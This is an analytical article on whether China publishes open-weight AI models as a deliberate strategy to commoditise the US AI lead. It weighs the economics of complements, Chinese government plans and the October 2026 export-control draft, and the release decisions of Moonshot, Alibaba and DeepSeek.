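# The claim that China open-sources AI models to commoditise the US lead

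## What the claim says and the economics behind it

Many commentators hold that China gives away AI models to take the profit out of the American AI industry. The claim starts from the fact that several of the strongest Chinese developers publish open-weight models, while the leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, called weights, and run or modify the model on their own machines. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's service or a partner's, either by subscription or through a paid API, which connects their software to a model running elsewhere. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most developers keep the training data and code to themselves.

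Four Chinese developers come up often in discussions of the claim. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing company, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University, makes GLM. The contrast between the two countries has exceptions. Meta helped popularise open weights with its Llama models in 2023, and OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight families while keeping their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its leading models for a while in 2026.

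### How the claim took shape

The programmer Joel Spolsky set out the economic idea in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), to explain why large public companies were paying engineers to write software that anyone could have for free. His explanation relies on complements, which are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so cheap flights to Miami increase demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains when the complements of its own product sell at the commodity price, the lowest that suppliers can sustain when they all offer the same thing. In Spolsky's account, Microsoft was careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence for its operating system, and also licensed it to the companies that cloned IBM's PC. Competition left the PC makers with thin margins, and Microsoft sold more operating systems.

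An observer can nearly always find a strategy that fits what a company did, and people who borrow Spolsky's argument can easily miss his warning about this. He read Netscape's release of its browser code as a move to make browsers a commodity, but conceded that Netscape's managers probably had no such plan and that its programmers had hit on a scheme that happened to fit.

Balaji Srinivasan, an American investor, applied the idea to China in a post of March 2025, two months after R1. He predicted a wave of Chinese open models and said the apparent goal was to take the profit out of AI software, because China makes its money on AI-enabled hardware. He had no inside knowledge and said in the post that he was inferring this goal from public statements. Packy McCormick, who writes the business newsletter Not Boring, made a related argument that summer, excerpted in kywch's *The US–China AI Bet*.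 He argued that America is betting on intelligence while China is betting on energy and physical action, and that whoever holds those two gets stronger as intelligence becomes abundant.

*Two Loops*, published in March 2026 by Ngor Luong, develops the industrial half of the argument more fully. Luong is a staff analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes two cycles that reinforce each other. In the digital cycle, developers download and adapt open models, and Chinese labs build on each other's improvements. In the physical cycle, factories, logistics firms and robot makers use the models, and their operations generate data that nobody can scrape from the internet and that makes later models better. Small specialised models connect the two cycles. For example, a model that inspects products on a Guangdong production line doesn't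 need frontier-scale computing, and using it produces more data to train it on.

In *Two Loops*, Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's approach reflects strategic preference or adaptation to necessity. The paper is nonetheless often cited as evidence of a Chinese master plan, and one of its headings is "State-Directed Open AI". It carries a disclaimer that publication does not imply the Commission's endorsement. Luong observes that state support corresponds with a rise in Chinese open models from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. That doesn't settle the question, because American open models also rose over the same years, from 213 to 622, a slower rate of growth but a larger absolute increase. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) states the claim more strongly, quoting Luong's paper as calling the strategy "a coherent doctrine", but that phrase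 does not occur in the paper's body.

Ben Thompson made the claim without hedging in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, written in July 2026 just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. He wrote, "The strategy for China is obvious: commoditize your complements." His evidence was a speech that month in which Xi Jinping tied openness to AI's move into the physical world, where China leads in areas like robotics. Thompson added that China also wants to weaken the American labs and deny the United States a lopsided advantage. He shows that China would have an interest in cheap AI, but not that anyone in Beijing chose open weights for this reason.

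### How cheap AI could enrich a robot maker

Thompson's two motives involve different economics, but the slogan does not distinguish between them. A Chinese open model is a substitute for an American closed one, since a customer uses one in place of the other. The complement is whatever the customer buys along with the model, such as a robot, a server or electricity. Kotasthane and his co-authors treat the attack on a rival's core product and the sale of infrastructure around free models as separate explanations. Undercutting a rival hurts the rival but earns nothing by itself, so the earnings have to come from the complement.

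An invented example shows the steps. A warehouse has $100,000 to spend on a robot and the AI that runs it. An American company sells the AI for $40,000. That leaves $60,000 for the robot, which costs $50,000 to build, so the robot maker earns $10,000. Now a Chinese developer publishes a model that does the job equally well. Anyone can run it, and competition among the firms that do so brings the price of the AI down to $10,000, roughly the cost of the computing. The warehouse could now pay up to $90,000 for the robot. Suppose the two sides settle on $75,000:

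| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the AI | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Price of the robot | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Robot maker's profit | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Left in the warehouse's budget | $0 | $15,000 |

The robot maker and the warehouse each gain $15,000, while the American company loses $30,000 of revenue. Sales should grow too, because a smaller warehouse with $85,000 to spend can now afford the pair.

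The result depends on robots staying scarce. If ten makers offered the same robot, they would bid its price back towards $50,000 and the buyer would keep nearly all the gain. Spolsky made this point about Sun Microsystems, a hardware company that promoted both free software and Java, which let programs run on anybody's hardware. Sun was helping to turn both software and hardware into commodities, and risked having nothing left to charge for. The argument about China therefore works only if Chinese manufacturers in particular have some advantage that rivals can't copy quickly, because a robot maker in the US or Japan can download the same weights.

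A price of zero does not make two products interchangeable. Spolsky counted the time and trouble of switching as part of the price, and noted that free office software had not turned Microsoft Office into a commodity. Running a model also costs money, even when the weights are free.

Some sellers make a profit even in a true commodity market. Thompson gives the example of three suppliers who can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, the market price is $20. The lowest-cost supplier earns $10 a unit, the middle one earns $5, and the highest-cost one only covers its running costs, with nothing left to pay for research or debt. So commoditising AI would ruin the high-cost suppliers, and it would hurt American labs only to the extent that they were among them.

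### From a company to a country

The companies in Spolsky's examples paid for the cheap complement and also profited from it. In the robot example, suppose that training the model cost $15 million. If the robot maker had trained and published the model itself, the extra $15,000 on each robot would cover that cost after 1,000 robots. But a separate developer trained it, so that developer bears the cost, while the robot maker gets the extra profit without having paid for the training.

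This is roughly the position of a Chinese company that mainly makes models. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, and point out that the cloud revenue free models generate goes to Alibaba and Tencent rather than to pure model developers. China as a whole may gain while the firm that made the decision loses money. For the pattern to be a national strategy in the full sense, somebody has to tell the developers to publish or reward them for doing so.

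Telling labs to release their models openly would be hard because there are so many of them. By early 2026 companies had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator. Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that Beijing could coordinate nearly that many labs, though they think it could manage five. Paying labs is more plausible, since public money is available. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists state-guided equity funds, public investment in computing, and vouchers that cut eligible firms' bills for computing, data and model services. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial vouchers cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud costs of training. But such vouchers help closed labs as much as open ones unless companies have to publish their models to get them. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have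 put millions into open-source AI specifically. This supports the argument more directly, although the sums are small compared with the cost of a single frontier model.

Some companies that pay to develop open models also profit from giving them away. Alibaba releases Qwen for free and rents out the cloud computing on which many developers run it. This is Spolsky's strategy in its original form, and it doesn't require state involvement. Alibaba doesn't capture all of the gain, because American cloud companies can host Qwen too, but it can judge for itself whether its share is large enough to justify the release.

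A developer with no cloud business may also have its own reasons to release open models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates, from 95 open models by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. The paper explains the rest by later gains, as outside developers build on the model and the company uses what it learns from their work to improve its next one. Three of the five companies are not Chinese, so a firm can evidently accept a short-run loss on openness without Beijing's support. However, the estimate assumes that each company chose the most profitable degree of openness, and it has no separate term for state support, so a subsidy could be covering part of the shortfall in the Chinese cases.

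In *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, Shao and Graylin (2026) reject outright the claim that China open-sources models as a strategy to commoditise the US lead, including the charge that it is "dumping" cheap models to drive American labs out of business. In their view, private companies that could not buy enough advanced chips published their weights to get help from researchers abroad and to let foreign cloud companies supply the computing power.

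### Three versions of the claim

People who repeat the claim often mean different things. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute in August 2026, states that the Chinese government itself "has spent three years giving away" its most capable AI. This is close to the strong version, in which Beijing directs or coordinates the releases to weaken American AI companies. Kotasthane and colleagues allow for a middle version: companies release models for their own reasons, and Beijing sees that this is useful and amplifies a trend it did not start. The weak version concerns only the effect of the releases. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, argues that models with something like 90 per cent of the capability at a fraction of the cost are starting to undermine the business logic of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could be true even if nobody in China intended it.

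Each version leads one to expect different evidence.

| Version | In documents | In company conduct | In prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Orders, targets or funding terms that require open release, with harm to US companies as a stated aim | Companies publish against their own commercial interest and go on publishing after they take the lead | Developers sell below cost for long periods, and state money covers the losses |
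| Middle | Praise and support for open source, tied to adoption at home, self-reliance or influence abroad | Releases begin before the support does, and each company opens or closes as its business requires | Prices follow costs and competition within China |
| Weak | Nothing in particular | Customers switch, and US companies respond with price cuts or open models of their own | US prices for comparable work fall faster after strong open releases than they did before |

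Conduct is probably the most informative column, because governments can keep orders secret and prices have many causes. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that companies are less likely to open a model the further it outperforms its rivals, and that large technology companies are more likely to open theirs. A Chinese lab that acts for profit should therefore grow more reluctant to release its models as it catches up, while a lab under instruction should keep releasing them. Alibaba's behaviour in 2026 is hard to interpret. It stopped releasing its best weights, then, around the time of Xi's speech, promised to release them again. Thompson suspects that the speech caused the reversal. If he is right, the episode still fits both the middle and strong versions of the claim, since a company may follow a hint from the leadership without receiving an order.

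Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models himself, judges in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* that AI was likely a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. He thinks companies likely chose the open strategy to catch up with American competitors and win users quickly. If so, the government was hardly involved for at least one of Hsu's three years of government generosity, and the strong version of the claim can apply only to what came after the breakthrough.

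Falling prices alone do little to distinguish between the versions of the claim. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, describes China as "thinning the margins of premium AI", a phrase that combines an effect with a purpose. Better chips, more efficient models and competition among American labs would push prices down even if no Chinese company had published a model, so a test of the weak version has to separate the effect of the open releases from a decline that was already under way.

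## What Chinese government statements and rules show

Chinese officials have written about open source in AI since 2017. The record contains a good deal of encouragement but no known order to publish model weights. Such an order would probably have left some trace in plans, funding terms or regulations. A draft export rule from October 2026 could stop a release.

### Plans and speeches from 2017 to 2026

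Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the slogan "open source and openness" to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, made it a basic principle. At the time it meant sharing code and research across industries. The drafters can't have had American model prices in mind, because OpenAI wasn't selling anything yet.

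The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in 2021, encouraged companies to open their software source code and hardware designs and promised support for open-source communities. This was general software policy, and it came more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

In July 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed cross-border open-source communities to lower the barriers to using AI. A month later the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which is mainly about spreading the use of AI across the economy. It offered support for communities that share models, tools and data sets, and encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes another passage from the plan, on helping countries of the Global South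 to strengthen their AI. The stated aims of openness in both documents are wider use and international influence, and neither mentions taking business from American companies.

Ben Thompson rested his case on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the first of the four points in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said that AI "is moving from the digital world into the physical world", called for open source and sharing, and then turned immediately to upgrading traditional industries. So Thompson is right that Xi discussed openness and physical industry together. Xi's stated purpose was that "all sectors and businesses can benefit from AI". Later in the speech he praised Chinese manufacturing, and he presented the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, as an opportunity for other countries. He did not connect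 any of this to the price of AI or to American AI companies. The closest he came to criticising Washington was when he called for opposition to "overstretching the national security concept".

Webster thinks people have read too much into Xi's line on open source. Xi's second point was that AI must be secure and controllable, and he ended with a warning about loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and a key regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasising both equally. Webster concludes that Beijing is embracing open models but has not decided how to balance them against security.

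Thompson's reading addresses why China would want openness, while Webster's addresses how firm the commitment is. The two are compatible, since a government can want cheap AI for its factories and still worry about what it is giving away. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies finds both high hopes for physical AI and a precondition of firm human control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China infers a more competitive motive, a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking.

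### Why Beijing might tolerate the releases

Webster notes that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risks unacceptable. The benefits he lists are mostly modest: Chinese technology in workflows around the world, some goodwill, perhaps more customers for Chinese cloud services, and attention that helps start-ups raise money and hire. He adds that if China's leaders also want to retaliate against the United States over chip controls, cheap open models challenge the high prices of the American giants.

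Webster doubts that Beijing will clamp down on open models once they help dissidents, as many people expect. Identity checks and surveillance would make it hard for anyone to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens unnoticed, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a clampdown, though that risk has evidently not led Beijing to impose one so far.

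Cheung and Wang go further and call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy". The strategy they describe is largely defensive. China has far less computing power than the United States, so it gains when developers elsewhere improve its models. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights are public. Government offices, banks and the military can run an open model offline, where no supplier can cut them off. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese developer could give its weights to a ministry without publishing them.

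The frankest statements come from legal scholars. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries which accept Chinese models as a public good will also accept the technical standards that come with them. He and a co-author note that American regulators would find it hard to block the spread of published model weights. Academics can influence policy through journal articles, but they do not announce it, and these scholars' arguments concern technical standards and the spread of Chinese models rather than the revenue of American labs.

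### What public money pays for

Funding terms are better evidence of government direction than speeches, because a company has to meet them to get the money. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) gives figures for local computing vouchers. Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan to about 40 firms in March 2025. Hangzhou sets aside 250 million yuan a year, and Beijing's Yizhuang development zone sets aside 100 million.

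The refund rate depends on whose chips the company uses. Yizhuang refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on others, while Hangzhou pays 30 and 20 per cent. The incentive Sun documents is to buy Chinese hardware. He mentions no condition about publishing model weights, though an individual scheme may have one in its terms.

Yizhuang also caps its refund at 20 million yuan (a little under $3 million) per firm, less than 2 per cent of the training cost that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate. The local grants that Luong reports are the only known public money tied directly to openness.

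Sun argues more broadly that firms don't need orders, because subsidies and regulation make it cheapest to do what the state prefers. That could apply to open weights too, if the state paid for them. But Sun also describes detailed state instructions for generative AI services. Before a company can offer one to the Chinese public, it must register the service and submit a security assessment of more than 100 pages, covering training data, content safety and emergency plans. Sun does not list open release among the requirements.

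### The July talks on foreign access

In the summer of 2026, commerce ministry officials led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. Two of them said the limits under discussion covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described a further proposal to stop foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, and said the controls would probably be introduced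 in the next revision of China's export-control catalogue.

In May, the legal expert Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of limits on open models at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Cheung and Wang report. For basic open-source technology, developers would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish the most sensitive technology.

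These talks count against the strong version of the claim. If Beijing were using open releases to ruin American labs, it would be odd to consider withholding the models that compete with them most directly. But a government could still pursue that goal by keeping its very best models at home and releasing many that are nearly as good.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft is much less strict on open models than Chen's proposal. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The state news agency Xinhua carries the text of the announcement on its Chinese site, in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (新华网, 2026).

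The magazine journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the tests for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted, meaning that its owner needs a licence to export it, if the model meets any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a capability ranking in the global top 10

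Exporting a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted whatever the model's size, and companies could not export one trained on "core data" at all.

The ministries made two concessions for open source. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, and companies would get automatic licences for new open releases. In the ministry's question-and-answer statement, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a spokesperson said this would basically let companies export as soon as they file. The spokesperson said the AI controls were meant to keep the technology secure and controllable and to encourage open source, the same two aims that Webster had found in Xi's speech.

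Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it over the second threshold, the size limit, but the published model is outside the controls because Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is under the size limit. Its top-10 ranking would still bring it under the controls, but it is exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and closed, so it is not exempt.

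Now suppose that Moonshot trains a successor with 4 trillion parameters and hasn't yet published it. What it would need depends on how the model leaves China:

| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
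| Licenses the unpublished weights to a foreign company to run itself | Ordinary export licence |

The weights would be exempt once they were public, like K3's. But if Moonshot had trained the model on core data, the ban would apply and no licence could override it.

The rules therefore favour openness, because Moonshot could more easily give its weights to everyone than license them to one foreign customer. But selling API access is easier still, and a company could comply fully without publishing anything. The distinction makes little sense as a way to keep capability from Americans, who could download the published model, and more sense as a way to stop foreigners from acquiring unpublished know-how or whole companies. 荣 connects the new rules with Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026.

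The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. The thresholds and automatic licences remain proposals until the ministries bring a final catalogue into force. In the meantime, companies have an interim duty to register. Since 16 October, this duty has applied to anyone who transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and to other cases that the ministry specifies. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty covers them, and report who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what expected price.

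An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, so publishing weights presumably counts as the second of these cases, and companies have acted as if it does. A week after the announcement, MiniMax, a developer listed in Hong Kong, told the stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several models, some not yet released, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the same day that DeepSeek had registered too. The duty has not worked as a disguised ban, at least for these two companies. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the draft as Beijing making clear that it could stop the outflow but is choosing not to.

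### Encouragement or direction

Having the power to stop releases does not show that the government decided to cause them. Webster infers from K3 and its predecessors that Beijing found the risk acceptable, which supports the middle version of the claim as well as the strong one. The October draft is slight evidence against government direction. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the state media outlet 玉渊谭天 that officials had adjusted the draft as the industry developed and had taken up many of the companies' concerns. If so, some of the influence ran from the companies to the government. State media have an interest in describing the process as consultative, but the draft does leave room for the releases that companies were already making.

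The lack of any known rule requiring companies to publish model weights is some evidence against the claim. Such a rule would have to reach many companies, and Beijing has readily put its other demands on model developers in writing. It matters less that Xi did not tell foreign guests about a plan to undercut US AI companies, because he would be unlikely to do so even if one existed.

Private pressure on a few leading labs is harder to rule out. The summer meetings became public only because people spoke to Reuters without authorisation, and a meeting at which officials urged companies to publish could have stayed secret. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, and DigiChina's editors call the timing "seemingly coordinated". It may have been, but a company with a strong new model would want to launch it during the country's biggest AI conference anyway.

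## What the companies say and do

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why he published models in an interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌 in July 2024, six months before R1. He said that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, because others catch up anyway, and that DeepSeek's lasting asset was its team. He also said that the company gave up little by publishing and earned respect for it, and that engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. Liang was trying to recruit such engineers, so he had a reason to give this account. But a hedge fund funded DeepSeek, so he had less need than most founders to persuade investors that openness would make money.

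Other Chinese labs have similar reasons. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at these labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Outsiders can test a published model for themselves, which helps a little-known lab more than a famous one.

### Earning money from a free model

Alibaba has the most obvious commercial motive, because many developers run Qwen on cloud computing they rent from Alibaba. Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, praised Qwen's "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing" in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think such decisions may bring customers from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud business.

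Alibaba's cloud business is growing, at great expense. In the group's results for April to June 2026, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), chief executive Eddie Wu reported that cloud revenue from outside customers had risen 45 per cent in a year. Over the same period, the group's operating profit fell 57 per cent and 44.7 billion yuan ($6.6 billion) more cash went out than came in, so Wu had an incentive to tell investors that AI was paying off. Management said on the earnings call that the value in AI was, in the short term, mainly in chips and cloud infrastructure, according to the summary in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. A company that believes this can afford to give models away. However, the 45 per cent rise is poor evidence that open weights bring in customers, because Alibaba was keeping its best models closed that quarter.

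DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own. Meinhardt and colleagues describe them as working with other companies' clouds and installing models on clients' own machines. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies had adopted local versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Anyone may install free weights, but a ministry or bank will often pay for help in adapting them. This work brought in about 85 per cent of Z.ai's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026. Its total revenue that year was only about 312 million yuan, and it lost almost 3 billion. A company is liable for false statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than claims made in an interview. The losses don't show that Z.ai was acting against its own interest by publishing its weights, since closed American labs were losing money too.

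Openness also helps Chinese companies sell abroad. Many foreign businesses would hesitate to send their data to a server run by a Chinese company, but if they can download the model, they can run it on their own servers or through a local provider. An American lab has less need to offer an American bank that option. This could partly explain why Chinese companies are more open with their models than American ones, even without any instruction from Beijing.

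Shao and Graylin argue that open models make money the way open-source software does, because most users would rather pay someone to run the model than run it themselves. That is probably true, but their examples of companies that collect this money are Groq and Fireworks, two American firms, and a model's developer gets a share only if it has arranged one.

### Moonshot runs out of computing power

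Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, and it published the model's weights on 27 July. The company did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment, so its motives have to be inferred from its situation.

Publishing K3's weights could help Moonshot reach users it doesn't have the computing power to serve. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made this point to Scientific American before the release. He expected hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3, which would then run on computing power that others had paid for. If Moonshot had enough machines for one million subscribers and three million people wanted the model, keeping K3 closed would send two million of them to competitors, perhaps for good. If the weights were public, some of those two million would use K3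 through another company's cloud and get used to building on Kimi. Moonshot would earn nothing from them directly, but it couldn't have served them anyway, and it could still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

The drawback of publishing comes later, once Moonshot has more machines and must compete for customers with hosts that paid nothing to train the model. Publishing is therefore most attractive to a developer while its computing power is scarce, and Moonshot would probably become less generous if the shortage eased. It has already sought something in return, as the licence for its earlier K2 models requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit Kimi.

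Moonshot had published K2 a year earlier, so the rush for subscriptions did not cause the policy. Publishing K3 did not give away a lead over the Americans either, since Moonshot's own tests put it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A company acting for profit has most reason to publish its models while it is still a challenger, as Moonshot was.

### Alibaba opens and closes

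Alibaba's conduct is a better test, because it changed direction several times while the government's public line stayed much the same.

| Date | Model | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 family at launch | Open |
| September 2025 | Alibaba's first model with over a trillion parameters | Closed |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, under Alibaba's own licence |
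| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Alibaba's move towards closed models in spring 2026 was narrower than people often suggest. The company had always sold its top series, Max, as a closed product, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. The new step in April was to keep the successor to Qwen3-Omni closed, when Qwen3-Omni itself, which handles sound and images as well as text, had been open. Digital Today reported that Alibaba Cloud, citing download figures, said the Omni series was relatively unpopular with developers. Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, said the priority was always a flagship with the best possible performance, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not especially urgent.

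The people who said this treat openness as marketing and drop it when it isn't working. Money was also a factor. The Decoder reported that Alibaba wanted more revenue from business customers while its cloud division faced intense competition from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Alibaba was aiming for $100 billion in AI revenue over five years.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, Xi Jinping called for open source on 17 July, and on 19 July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported on the preview in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, when publication was still weeks away. Alibaba launched the finished model on 3 August and said the weights would follow the next week. 于 (2026) noted in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* that this was the first time Alibaba had opened a Max model.

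*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported the release of the weights later in August, and Qwen has a download page for them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But Alibaba wrote its own licence for the model instead of using the permissive standard one it had given Qwen3. Forkast calls the new licence restrictive and thinks Alibaba wrote it to keep control of the market among large companies.

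Ben Thompson suspects that Xi's speech caused the change, but the only evidence he offers in Stratechery is the timing. His explanation is slightly more plausible because the Max series had never been open, so Alibaba wasn't just going back to an old habit. Alibaba also has reason to listen closely to the leadership. Its co-founder Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view after clashing with the Communist Party over regulation, and returned for a prominent meeting with Xi only in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

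But K3 came out the day before the speech, so the timing fits a commercial explanation equally well. Once customers could download a model as good as K3, Alibaba would find it hard to charge much for a closed model of similar quality, so it would lose less revenue by publishing its own. Yicai Global gives roughly this explanation, describing the decision as a response to other Chinese firms that had won market share with cheap open models. Nobody has produced a message from an official to Alibaba or found an Alibaba executive who says there was one.

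The political explanation became less likely, at least in its stronger forms, when Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the overseas price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. That is a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max, which *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) lists at $2 and $6. If Xi's speech was an instruction to publish the best models, Alibaba followed it for only one release. That release could still have been a gesture to the leadership, made when the leadership was watching and K3 had already reduced what Alibaba would lose by publishing the weights.

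ByteDance kept its flagship Doubao models closed but published a smaller one, Seed-OSS, in August 2025. It has very popular apps and a cloud service, so it has less need for others to distribute its models. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company published ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such moves partly to competitive pressure from the success of open models. Baidu later kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. All these companies answer to the same government, but their business positions explain their choices much better than any common policy does. Beijing could still be steering one or two labs, but a plan to undercut American prices would be unlikely to leave out the best models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu.

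### Did American chip controls do it?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Shao and Graylin think Chinese companies open-source their models in response to the resulting shortage. Moonshot's experience in July fits their account.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examined projects related to language models on GitHub, where programmers share code. It counted forks, the copies that developers make of a project in order to work on it. Around major American policy events, forks of projects associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. Chinese research also shifted towards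 techniques that save computing, such as compressing models.

This supports the idea that scarcity made open tools more useful in China. It is weaker evidence about why companies publish, because copying a repository is a different decision from giving away a model that cost millions to train. Other events also make the effect of the controls hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the first big controls, and that alone would have led Chinese developers to look for models they could use. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim to have shown a cause.

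A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic was also short of computing power in 2026, and it responded by renting more from competitors and charging high prices. Chinese labs have fewer sellers to turn to, but ByteDance and Alibaba faced the same American controls as Moonshot and still kept some or all of their best models closed. Chan seems about right that the restrictions make open weights more attractive but don't fully explain why labs release them.

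A commercial motive does not rule out a political one. A company that publishes models to find users also serves Beijing's aims for open source, whether or not it cares about them. Commercial and state interests are mixed from the start at some firms, such as Z.ai, which has state bodies among its investors. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support has contributed substantially to the rise of Chinese open models but is not the only cause. The motives are easier to tell apart when profit and policy conflict, and the clearest case so far is Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba chose to keep closed.

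### The dispute over distillation

American labs say Chinese companies can afford to give models away because they copied part of the work through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The technique is ordinary. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, and published them. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's closed model in violation of its terms of service.

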